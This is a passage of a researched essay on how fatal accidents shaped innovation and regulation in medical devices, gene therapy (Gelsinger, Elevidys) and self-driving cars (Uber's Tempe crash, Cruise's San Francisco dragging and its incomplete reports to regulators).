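The two patent results are not directly comparable, though, because the implant study counts every kind of implant patent, while the CT study's headline figure counts only safety patents. Patents that made implants safer might have held up better than the rest, but the implant study did not count them separately. Still, the contrast also appears in companies' applications to sell new products, which fell for implants but were about 30% higher than expected for radiation devices of all kinds.

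### What patents leave out

Patents are an incomplete measure of safety work. A hospital that trains its operators better, or a manufacturer that rewrites its manual, may prevent more overdoses than a new invention but will have nothing to patent. A patent also doesn't show that anyone used the invention or was safer because of it.

Patent counts can also be slow to show a response. Makers began releasing scanners with new safety features soon after 2010, but the increase in radiation safety patents did not become statistically significant until 2013. These first products used unpatentable changes or technology the makers already had.

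Sometimes the effect does not appear in patents. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) examined lawsuits against leading makers of medical devices. Companies that had been sued launched fewer new products, and so did others that sold the same kind of device, but the paper found no slowdown in the companies' patenting.

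## The death of Jesse Gelsinger and gene therapy

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he died in September 1999, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him an experimental gene therapy. *Twenty Years Later, What Have We Learned from Jesse Gelsinger's Death?* (Biopolitical Times, 2019) notes that many accounts lament that his death set the field back ten years. Gene therapy did stop growing for about a decade. But a government panel had already warned in 1995 that nobody had shown that the treatments worked, and from 2002 a different gene therapy gave several children leukaemia.

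### How gene therapy works

Some people fall ill because one of their genes is faulty and their bodies cannot make a protein they need. Gene therapy puts a working copy of the gene into their cells. DNA does not easily enter cells by itself, but viruses do, so researchers take a virus, remove genes it needs to multiply, and add the human gene. The altered virus is called a viral vector.

Doctors can put the vector straight into the patient's body or, as *Progresses towards safe and efficient gene therapy vectors* explains, take cells out, add the gene in a laboratory and return the cells to the patient. Both methods have risks. The immune system may attack the vector, and this reaction killed Gelsinger. Some vectors insert their DNA into the patient's chromosomes, where it can disturb other genes, and this caused the leukaemia.

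### The trial

Many of Gelsinger's cells could not make a liver enzyme called OTC, which the body needs to get rid of ammonia. Babies with no OTC usually die. According to Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case*, Gelsinger had a mild form and controlled it with drugs and a low-protein diet. He had been in a coma in December 1998, but by 1999 his disease seemed generally under control.

The trial was designed to find a safe dose, not to cure him, so the researchers gave successive small groups of volunteers larger doses of the vector, an altered adenovirus. They had first planned to treat dying newborns, who had the most to gain. They chose mildly ill adults instead because adults could consent for themselves and because side effects are hard to recognise in a baby who is already dying. Some members of the federal committee that reviewed the plan in 1995 objected to this choice, but the committee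 approved the plan by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions.

On 13 September Gelsinger received the highest dose, about 38 trillion virus particles, through a tube into the artery that feeds the liver. Seventeen people had been treated before him, one of them at the same dose relative to body weight. They had fevers, muscle aches and abnormal blood tests, but nothing life-threatening. About 18 hours after the infusion Gelsinger became confused and his skin turned yellow. His immune system was reacting violently to the virus. His blood began to clot throughout his body, his lungs and other organs failed, and he died on 17 September.

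The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, later suggested that the virus had filled all the places in the liver where it could attach, and that the excess had spread to the rest of the body.

### What investigators found

The researchers had broken several of their own rules:

- On the day of the infusion, Gelsinger's liver was working too poorly for him to qualify for the trial.
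- Some earlier volunteers had liver reactions so severe that the researchers should have paused the trial. They continued, and did not promptly tell the FDA.
- They were also slow to report that some monkeys had died after high doses of an adenovirus vector.
- They had promised to exclude more people at risk of liver damage, but did not.
- The consent form did not mention the monkeys' deaths or the other volunteers' serious side effects.

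The university maintained that nobody could have foreseen the death. The monkey tests partly support this. The monkeys that died had received about 17 times Gelsinger's dose for their weight, and those given his dose had only minor liver trouble. But the researchers could have kept him safe without foreseeing his reaction, because he would not have received the vector that day if they had followed the trial's entry rule.

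James Wilson, who ran the university's gene therapy institute and sponsored the trial, had also helped found Genovo, a company that had the rights to market his discoveries. He and his family owned 30% of Genovo, which gave the institute more than $4 million a year. A university committee had examined the arrangement in 1995. The draft minutes of one meeting included a question about how Wilson and the university could avoid liability if a patient died, but the final version left it out. The committee let Wilson keep his shares, without voting rights.

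Wilson said that money had played no part in any clinical decision, but he had no way to prove it. Steinbrook finds no evidence that money contributed to the death. Less than a year after Gelsinger died, another company agreed to buy Genovo, and Wilson's share came to about $13.5 million in stock, which later lost much of its value.

### The penalties

In January 2000 the FDA stopped all human trials at the institute, which closed for good in 2002. Gelsinger's family sued in September 2000 and settled two months later for an undisclosed sum.

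The federal case lasted until 2005. The government alleged that the researchers had misdescribed the trial in grant applications and progress reports, violating a law against false claims for public money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005) gives the settlement terms. The university paid $517,496, and a children's hospital in Washington, where one of the researchers worked, paid $514,622. Wilson could not sponsor a clinical trial for five years, and two colleagues had to work under supervision for three. None of them admitted wrongdoing.

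After Gelsinger's death, the NIH and the FDA reminded other researchers that they had to report serious side effects. The NIH soon received nearly 700 reports, some about earlier deaths. In one cancer trial, three of the first six patients had died by June 1999. Those patients were terminally ill, so their deaths revealed little about the treatment. Gelsinger's death revealed much more about the risks of gene therapy because he had been fairly well and the vector itself killed him.

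The government set up a new office to protect research volunteers, inspected gene therapy trials more often and opened a public database of them in 2004. But by 2007 Congress had not passed a law in response, though it had done so after earlier drug disasters. One likely reason is that the FDA could already stop a trial.

### A field already in trouble

By June 1995 researchers had tried gene transfer on 597 people. The NIH was spending about $200 million a year on related research, and industry was probably spending more. Harold Varmus, the NIH's director, asked a panel of scientists whether this money was well spent.

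*Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment* (Orkin and Motulsky, 1995) found that no trial had definitively shown that a gene therapy worked, and that every available vector had shortcomings. Researchers could learn little from many of the trials because they lacked proper controls or clear measures of success. The panel accused scientists and their sponsors of "overselling" their results, and warned that this could destroy confidence in the field. It wanted more laboratory research on vectors and on how patients' bodies respond to them.

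Varmus thought the field had listened. In a speech three and a half years later, which would be around June 1999, he said that researchers were doing more basic research and had become more restrained about their results, as Strickland reported in the trade newsletter BioWorld Today. Researchers nevertheless started more trials that year than ever before.

### The leukaemia cases

In 2000 French doctors reported the first clear success. They had treated children with X-SCID, an inherited disease that leaves a child almost without an immune system. They took blood-forming cells from the children's bone marrow, used a retrovirus to add the missing gene, and put the cells back.

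A retrovirus inserts its DNA into a cell's chromosomes, so the cell's descendants inherit the new gene. That makes the treatment last, but researchers could not control where the DNA landed. In some cells it landed next to LMO2, a gene that can cause cancer, and switched the gene on. By the end of 2002, two of the first ten children treated had developed an illness like leukaemia.

In January 2003, the FDA stopped American trials that used retroviruses in blood-forming cells, and in April it eased the ban (*DNA as Therapeutics*). *CRISPR Gene Therapy* reports that five children in these and similar trials eventually developed leukaemia and one died. A sixth case appeared about fifteen years later (*Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches*).

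These cases were unrelated to the immune reaction that killed Gelsinger, and correcting every fault in his trial would not have prevented them. They were also harder to dismiss as one team's carelessness, because they happened in the only kind of gene therapy that had brought patients a lasting benefit.

### How far the field shrank

A database of trials around the world shows what happened in these years. Edelstein, Abedi and colleagues (2004), in *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide 1989–2004*, give the number of new trials that won approval each year:

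| Year | New trials |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 66 |
| 1996 | 51 |
| 1997 | 79 |
| 1998 | 64 |
| 1999 | 113 |
| 2000 | 94 |
| 2001 | 96 |
| 2002 | 76 |
| 2003 | 53 |

The number of new gene therapy trials fell by 17% in 2000, after Gelsinger's death. It had fallen further in 1996 and 1998, by 23% and 19%, without any famous accident. After those drops, the number recovered strongly in 1997 and 1999, but it hardly recovered in 2001. Even so, researchers started more trials in 2000 and in 2001 than in any year before 1999.

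The deeper fall came in 2002 and 2003. The leukaemia cases can explain some of it, though the first did not appear until August 2002. The crash in technology and biotechnology shares that began in 2000 would also have made trials harder to pay for. Later versions of the database raised the count for 2003 from 53 to 81, so the fall was much milder than it looked at the time.

The long-run totals also suggest that the field stalled rather than collapsed. Edelstein and colleagues counted 918 trials by January 2004, and *Why commercialization of gene therapy stalled* (Ledley, McNamee and colleagues, 2013) put the total at more than 1,800. If the two counts are comparable, researchers started about 100 trials a year between them, not far below the 1999 record. *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery* is therefore wrong to say that the deaths and illnesses basically brought development to a halt.

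Funding seems to have suffered more than trials did. *Gene Therapy Leaves a Vicious Cycle* describes a sharp decline in research grants, including grants for laboratory work and making vectors. The life-science consultancy BBLSA (2021) reports that people also stopped founding gene therapy companies. The University of North Carolina had plenty of vector technology to license, but one of its managers told BioPharma Dive that "the market was not receptive to gene therapy at the time".

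Monoclonal antibodies, another new class of biotechnology drug, are a poor comparison for gene therapy, although they fared much better in the same years. Several were already on sale by 1999, so their makers could show investors a working product. Gene therapy companies had asked investors for money while their methods were immature, and would probably have disappointed many of them even without an accident.

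### Safer vectors

The field recovered when researchers found better ways to deliver genes. Many turned to adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small virus not known to cause disease. It provokes a weaker immune reaction than adenovirus and mostly stays out of the chromosomes. By January 2004, only 19 of the 918 trials in the database had used it.

Researchers developed lentiviral vectors for treatments in which the gene has to enter the chromosomes. To make these vectors, researchers removed the viral switches that can turn on a neighbouring gene, as had happened with LMO2.

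Other researchers kept working on adenovirus. *The deLIVERed promises of gene therapy* reports that removing all the virus's own genes made it less toxic and left room for much longer human genes. This might not have saved Gelsinger, because the NIH thought his immune system had reacted partly to the virus's outer shell, which the stripped-down virus still has.

Safer vectors were available from 2007, according to *20 Years of Legislation*, and later trials succeeded in treating inherited blindness, haemophilia and some blood cancers. Doctors also learned to give steroids with a vector to calm the immune system, and to check the patient's liver for weeks afterwards.

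Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012. In 2017 the FDA approved two treatments that alter a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer, and on 19 December it approved Luxturna for an inherited form of blindness. *How will the field of gene therapy survive its success?* describes Luxturna as the first gene therapy in the United States that doctors put directly into the body. Zolgensma, for the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy, followed in 2019. In late 2023 the FDA approved two treatments for sickle cell disease. One, Casgevy, was the first treatment approved in the United States that is based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR (ASGCT and Citeline (2023)).

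The number of new gene therapy trials grew after an uncertain period in the early 2000s, according to Clinical Trials Arena. AJMC's *An Updated Snapshot of Gene Therapy Clinical Trials Worldwide* (2024) reports a total of 3,900 trials by March 2023. The preceding decade averaged roughly 200 new trials a year, twice the earlier rate.

### Did the death delay cures?

Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* states the common view in its title. On this view, people with blindness or muscle disease waited years longer for treatment than they had to. An interviewee in WHYY's *In clinical trials, the fate of Jesse Gelsinger echoes still* says that paperwork introduced since Gelsinger's death has made trials more expensive and may still be keeping treatments from patients.

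Others think the field needed the shock. Haseltine argues in *2 Deaths In China Reopen Gene Therapy Debates* that nearly every reckoning after a failure produced a safeguard that made a later cure possible.

Wilson's career fits this second view. After he was barred from running trials, he went back to the laboratory, and in 2005 he said he had spent the previous few years discovering and designing new vectors. Live Science credits him with contributing to later treatments for spinal muscular atrophy and inherited blindness.

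The 1995 panel had already told researchers that their vectors were inadequate and had recommended much the same laboratory work. Gelsinger's death made that advice harder to ignore, but it also drove away some of the funding the work required.

The claim of a ten-year delay also requires that there was a cure to delay. If Gelsinger had lived, researchers would have tested more adenovirus vectors like the one he received, and little in the results by then suggested that these would cure anyone. Patients more likely lost time in the 2000s, when universities were developing AAV with little help from investors. That could well have delayed treatments by some years, but probably not ten.

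### The Elevidys deaths

Gene therapy faced a similar shock in 2025, when it already had products on the market. One of them, Elevidys, made by the American company Sarepta, treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys boys' muscles. ASGCT and Citeline note that it was the first gene therapy for the disease when the FDA approved it in 2023.

In March and June 2025, Sarepta reported that two teenage boys had died of liver failure after taking one of its gene therapies for muscular dystrophy. Both had already lost the ability to walk. News emerged in July that a man had also died of liver failure in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, for a different muscular dystrophy.

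Elevidys uses AAV, the safer vector. But the gene has to reach muscles all over the body, so each patient receives roughly 220 times as many virus particles per kilogram as Gelsinger did. The two viruses are too different to compare their danger by dose, but the increase shows that researchers used some of the safety they had gained to give much larger doses.

On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. The company refused, but agreed three days later. A week after that, the agency let it resume supplying boys who could still walk. In November the FDA added its strongest type of warning, for liver failure, to the label and withdrew its approval for patients who cannot walk.

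The response was much narrower than in 2003, when the FDA stopped a whole class of trials after illnesses in another country. This time, other companies' AAV treatments stayed on sale. By 2025 the agency had records of hundreds of Elevidys patients and could see that those who had died were older, heavier boys at a later stage of the disease. Boys who could still walk also risked losing that ability while they waited for treatment.

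Sarepta has not recovered. Its chief executive, Doug Ingram, announced in February 2026 that he would retire, and in July the company appointed Michael Severino to replace him. *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026) reports that Elevidys sales were falling, competitors were emerging, and the company had lost most of its market value in two years.

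Other gene therapy companies were struggling too, but most of their problems began before the Elevidys deaths. Nehal's *What's going on with gene therapies?* lists several. Pfizer dropped its haemophilia treatment in February 2025, a month before Sarepta reported the first death, because few patients and doctors wanted it. Bluebird Bio, once worth $10 billion, sold itself that year for about $30 million, although it had three approved gene therapies.

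## Uber's fatal test drive in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a crash with a self-driving car. Unlike Jesse Gelsinger, who had volunteered for the experiment that killed him, Herzberg had not agreed to take part in a test. Less than three years later, Uber agreed to hand its self-driving unit to another company. Its main rivals kept testing after the crash, and one of them, Waymo, opened a paid taxi service in the same suburbs in December 2018.

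### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Uber's software drove the car along routes the company had mapped in advance. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software never classified her as a pedestrian:

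| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
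| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted where an object would go from its type and its earlier positions. But whenever its classification of Herzberg changed, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never had a long enough record to show that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber's engineers may have designed it this way because a new classification could mean a different object.

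The engineers also had not programmed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian and tracked their movement. Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks, because its operators often encountered them, and it used motorised dummies to train operators for this danger.

### Why the car did not brake

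The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to give it time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the wait began. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. This was a reasonable worry, since other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months.

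After the wait, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash. Otherwise, the software would sound an alarm and slow the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez took the wheel just before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The one-second wait probably mattered less than Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the car could brake. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, braking at once within those limits would have cut the speed at impact only to 30–35 mph. Braking as hard as the road allowed could have almost stopped the car.

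The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so the two could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands from the two systems.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system switched on, varying Herzberg's movements. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but a British test with a real car and a dummy also found that the car would avoid the collision or slow down considerably. Uber solved both technical problems within nine months of the crash.

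### The operator

These choices left Vasquez as the last safeguard. According to records, her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent about a third of the driving time looking down, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. It then installed a tablet that simplified the recording and gave both jobs to the driver so it could run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

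The second person could have spotted Herzberg or reminded Vasquez to watch the road. People pay less attention to a machine the more reliably it works, a problem researchers call automation complacency. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving.

Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. The company therefore had clear evidence that operators did not always watch the road, yet it still relied on one person to do so.

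### The findings on Uber and Arizona

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision as contributing factors, and traced both to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, but had no experience in that work. Uber's policy was to test operators for drugs, but it never tested Vasquez, even after the crash.

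The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment. It cited Arizona's weak oversight as well. Uber had moved its cars there from California in 2016 (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Uber puts brakes on self-driving car operation in Arizona*). Unlike California, Arizona did not require a permit for testing, and its governor, Doug Ducey, promised Uber "open arms and wide open roads" (CNN (2018)).

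Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash but did not change the rules. In late 2019, other companies could still test there as Uber had, without showing the state how they would keep their operators attentive. Pennsylvania responded more strongly, introducing a voluntary testing permit in July 2018. Officials told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced the permit. All six companies testing in Pennsylvania applied, and all put two people in each car.

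### What happened to Uber and Vasquez

Uber stopped its road tests everywhere the day after the crash. In May it closed its Arizona operation and laid off about 300 people. It resumed testing that December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

By then the software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks, and no longer delayed braking. Uber had gone back to two operators per car, and a new camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. A separate safety department began a reform that the company expected to take four to five years.

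In December 2020 the start-up Aurora agreed to take over Uber's self-driving unit, and Uber agreed to invest $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal (Aurora (2020)). Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020) cites a value of $4 billion for the unit, down from $7.25 billion in 2019.

The crash was only one reason for the sale. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) traces the programme's problems to more than a year before Herzberg's death. *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020) also mentions a damaging lawsuit by Waymo and costs of about $500 million a year. Uber's investors had been urging it to reconsider the programme, and then the pandemic cut its revenue.

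The timing also suggests that the crash was not the main cause. In 2019, a year after the crash, Toyota, its supplier Denso and the investment firm SoftBank put $1 billion into the unit (Debevoise & Plimpton's *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber’s Advanced Technologies Group* (2020)). They evidently thought it could recover. But the crash had taken the cars off the road for nine months, and the unit had little time to spare.

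Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. According to Fortune (2018), this avoided a court ruling on who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone. The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before, so the decision on criminal charges went to Sheila Polk, another county's attorney. In a short letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but did not explain why. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith said the letter "doesn't exonerate Uber" (Stanford CIS's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car*).

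Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reports that her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone beside her. They also blamed Uber for removing the second operator. By either account she was not watching the road, but Uber would bear more of the blame if she was reading work messages.

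### Whether the industry slowed down

Uber stopped its road tests after the crash. Toyota and the chip maker Nvidia also paused theirs, and the start-up nuTonomy stopped briefly in Boston at the city's request. Waymo and Cruise, which were further ahead, carried on. The Drive's *How Much New-Tech Transportation Death Will We Tolerate?* therefore overstated the effect when it claimed in 2018 that the crash had brought the self-driving industry to "a screeching halt".

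According to reports the companies filed with California, Waymo's cars drove about 350,000 test miles on the state's public roads in the year to November 2017 and about 1.27 million in the following year, which included the crash. Cruise's test mileage there rose from about 130,000 to about 450,000 over the same period. The crash did not halt their testing, though they might have driven even more without it.

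Investors also kept funding self-driving cars. About ten weeks after Herzberg's death, SoftBank agreed to put $2.25 billion into Cruise, and in October Honda promised it another $2.75 billion over 12 years. Waymo raised $2.25 billion in 2020.

Public fear rose at first. The motoring organisation AAA found that the share of Americans afraid to ride in a self-driving car went from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018. But it had been 78% in early 2017, so the crash may only have reversed an unusual dip. A Tesla driver using the company's driver-assistance system also died in California five days after Herzberg, which makes it harder to attribute the increase to Uber's crash.

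Waymo opened its paid service in Tempe and other suburbs of Phoenix on 5 December 2018, with a few hundred customers and operators still in the cars. In October 2020 it opened a service there to the public without operators, and by 2026 it was running these driverless cars for hire, known as robotaxis, in several American cities.

Many companies missed their targets after 2018. Newsday says the death forced them to slow down, but Chapman and Hull describe a wider realisation that even basic self-driving cars would take much more time and money than expected. That difficulty would have delayed the industry even without the accident.

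### The bill that stalled in the Senate

In September 2017 the House of Representatives had passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote. Federal safety standards were written for cars with human drivers, and each manufacturer could get exemptions for only 2,500 cars a year. The bill would have raised that limit in stages to 100,000. It would also have stopped states from setting their own performance standards for self-driving cars, and required companies to send safety assessments to the federal government. A Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, that October.

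Several Democratic senators then blocked a quick vote, so the bill had stalled before Herzberg died. On 14 March 2018, four days before the crash, five of the senators wrote that the bill would override state rules even if federal ones never replaced them.

John Thune, the bill's chief sponsor, argued that the crash made a federal law more urgent. Opponents could now cite a death when arguing that the cars were not ready. Thune tried to attach the bill to other legislation later that year but failed, and it expired when that Congress ended in January 2019.

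The crash probably helped to end the self-driving bill's chances of passing, although the senators' earlier objections might have been enough. The bill would mainly have made it easier to put new cars on the road, so a death helped its opponents. The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths had helped the supporters of the stalled bill of that time, because it would have tightened the rules.

But the bill's failure also left safety assessments voluntary. In November 2019 the NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, require an assessment from every company testing on public roads and evaluate each one. Only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California. The NTSB also took its findings to the Senate's commerce committee, but Congress did not revive the bill.

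### Voluntary standards and the 2021 order

In March 2020, NHTSA replied to the recommendations (NHTSA, 2020), but the safety reports stayed voluntary. Uber published an expanded report that August, after the NTSB had criticized its culture (Laing, 2020).

Industry groups wrote their own standards. In 2019 Ford, General Motors and Toyota formed a safety consortium with SAE International, an engineers' association. Its first guidance covered how to choose, train and supervise the operators of test cars, which was close to what had gone wrong in Tempe. The product-testing company UL developed UL 4600, a standard for judging a company's whole argument that its car is safe, but it was mainly for finished vehicles rather than tests. Unlike the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, neither group sent inspectors to check its members.

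On 29 June 2021 NHTSA ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes. It used its existing power to investigate defects, so it did not need a new law. For example, if someone died or went to hospital and the car's automated system had been on within 30 seconds of the crash, the company had to report the crash within a day of learning of it. For self-driving cars, companies also had to report minor crashes every month.

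The order came more than three years after Herzberg's death, under a different president. It also covered driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's, and NHTSA was by then investigating a series of Tesla crashes, so the Tempe crash was at most one reason for it. Under the order, the regulator learned of crashes after they happened, but federal rules still did not require a company to submit a safety plan before testing its cars on public roads.

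## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permit, partly because the company had not told officials about the dragging. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the service. Cruise's main rival, Waymo, kept its permit and had about 4,000 robotaxis by October 2026.

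### Paid rides at any hour

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services, voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Both companies could already offer these rides for free, as the law firm DWT's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) explains, and Cruise had charged for some rides since June 2022.

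The city had fought the change for months. Its transport officials wrote that the technology was "not ready for unconstrained commercial deployment", and the president of the police officers' union objected too, according to TTNews. The CPUC postponed the vote twice before approving the change, and the city then asked it to put the permits on hold.

Many of the complaints were about robotaxis that stopped in the road and blocked traffic or fire engines. Within days of the vote, a line of stalled Cruise cars clogged the North Beach district. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the car's passenger was hurt. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues California's safety permits for self-driving cars, told Cruise to halve its fleet.

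### The crash

GM and Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's dealings with regulators, and Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate the crash. Cruise filed both reports with the CPUC, with parts of the engineering analysis blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

At about 9:29 that night, the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and its driver fled. She tumbled over the Nissan's hood and roof and landed in front of the robotaxi.

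The robotaxi was doing about 19 mph. It braked so late that it had slowed by at most half a mile an hour when it hit the woman, and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped for a twentieth of a second, then set off again to pull over, with her still underneath, and reached 7.7 mph.

Exponent traced this second movement to two mistakes. The software's response to a collision depended partly on where the car had been hit. After a serious frontal collision the car would stay stopped, but after what the software classed as a milder side impact it would move to the edge of the road. The software located the impact using the object's last tracked position. The woman was so close to the front of the car that the bodywork hid all but her raised leg from the lidar sensors. The leg was bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact.

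Even then, the robotaxi should have had no reason to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's digital map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software kept looking for a place to stop. The car could have driven up to 100 feet, but it stopped after 20 because the woman's body was holding back a wheel and the software treated the uneven wheel speeds as a fault. A side camera showed her legs the whole time, but the software never identified them.

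Exponent found no broken sensor or software malfunction, but Cruise had not designed the system to handle a person lying under the front of the car.

### Whether the robotaxi could have missed her

Cruise said in a blog post that its car had "unavoidably" struck her. Exponent concluded more cautiously that the car might not have been able to avoid her and that a human driver probably could not have. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, disagrees in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), pointing to Exponent's own finding that the car would have stopped in time if it had braked the moment she entered its lane.

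A rough calculation narrowly supports Koopman. The pedestrian landed about 21 feet ahead of a car traveling at 18 mph. On a dry road, hard braking from that speed takes about 14 feet, and the car would cover another 5 feet if the brakes took a fifth of a second to act. It would then have stopped about two feet short of her.

Nearly five seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, its software predicted that her path and the Nissan's could meet, but Cruise had not programmed it to consider collisions between other road users. The software lost track of her after the Nissan hit her, much as Uber's software had kept losing Elaine Herzberg's path in Tempe. Cruise staff told Quinn Emanuel that it was unrealistic to expect the car to track a person through such a crash. But a driver who saw a car hit someone a few feet away would brake without knowing where that person would land.

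The dragging was much easier to prevent. Contractors in Arizona who helped the cars remotely could see and hear the scene within five seconds, while the robotaxi was still pulling over. Koopman's follow-up paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), argues that the car should have waited for their approval before moving. Koopman suspects that Cruise made its cars so quick to clear the road because it had been criticized for blocking traffic, which would mean it accepted a small risk of accidents like this one to reduce those blockages.

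### What Cruise told officials

The first news reports blamed the robotaxi for the whole accident and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise's managers had a video that showed otherwise, though it ended before the dragging, and they spent the night trying to correct the story.

At 3.45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues in an internal chat that the car had moved with the woman under it. Staff discussed this at a 6.00 meeting that more than 100 employees joined, and the senior leaders discussed it at 6.45. The leaders decided not to change their public statement. The press office kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop right after the impact, and several outlets published this.

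Cruise briefed five sets of officials that day. Quinn Emanuel reconstructed what each of them learned:

| Officials | Video on 3 October | What Cruise said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | Nothing |
| NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator | Cut out before the dragging, but Cruise sent the full file that afternoon | Nothing |
| DMV | Disputed; Cruise sent the full file on 13 October | Nothing |
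| City transport, police and fire departments | Full video, several times | Confirmed it when they asked |
| CPUC | None; Cruise sent the full file on 19 October | Nothing |

Cruise planned to play the video and let it "speak for itself". The engineer who played it was working from home, and his internet connection kept failing. Before the NHTSA meeting, a company lawyer had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue", and the team had prepared an answer in case anyone asked. Because the video had cut out, NHTSA didn't ask about the movement, and Cruise didn't bring it up.

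Cruise also had to send NHTSA written reports one day and ten days after the crash, with details from before, during and after it. Both reports left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted the first said he did not know about the dragging, and two people senior to him had to approve that report before he filed it. Cruise corrected the account a month after the crash, when GM pressed it to.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead them. Its best evidence against deliberate concealment is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to the city the same day.

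But the law firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview any regulators. Its own report also contains awkward evidence, such as some employees' recollection that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging. When the DMV asked for a video on 10 October, Cruise waited three days and then showed one without the camera angles that best captured the dragging. It uploaded the right file only after officials objected. Cruise's leaders undoubtedly chose to withhold the truth from the press. They knew about the dragging by the morning after the accident, but the public first heard of it on 6 October, when *Forbes* quoted a city politician.

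### Why the omission cost more than the crash

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because the cars might not respond safely after hitting someone, and because the company's silence had made it harder for officials to judge that danger.

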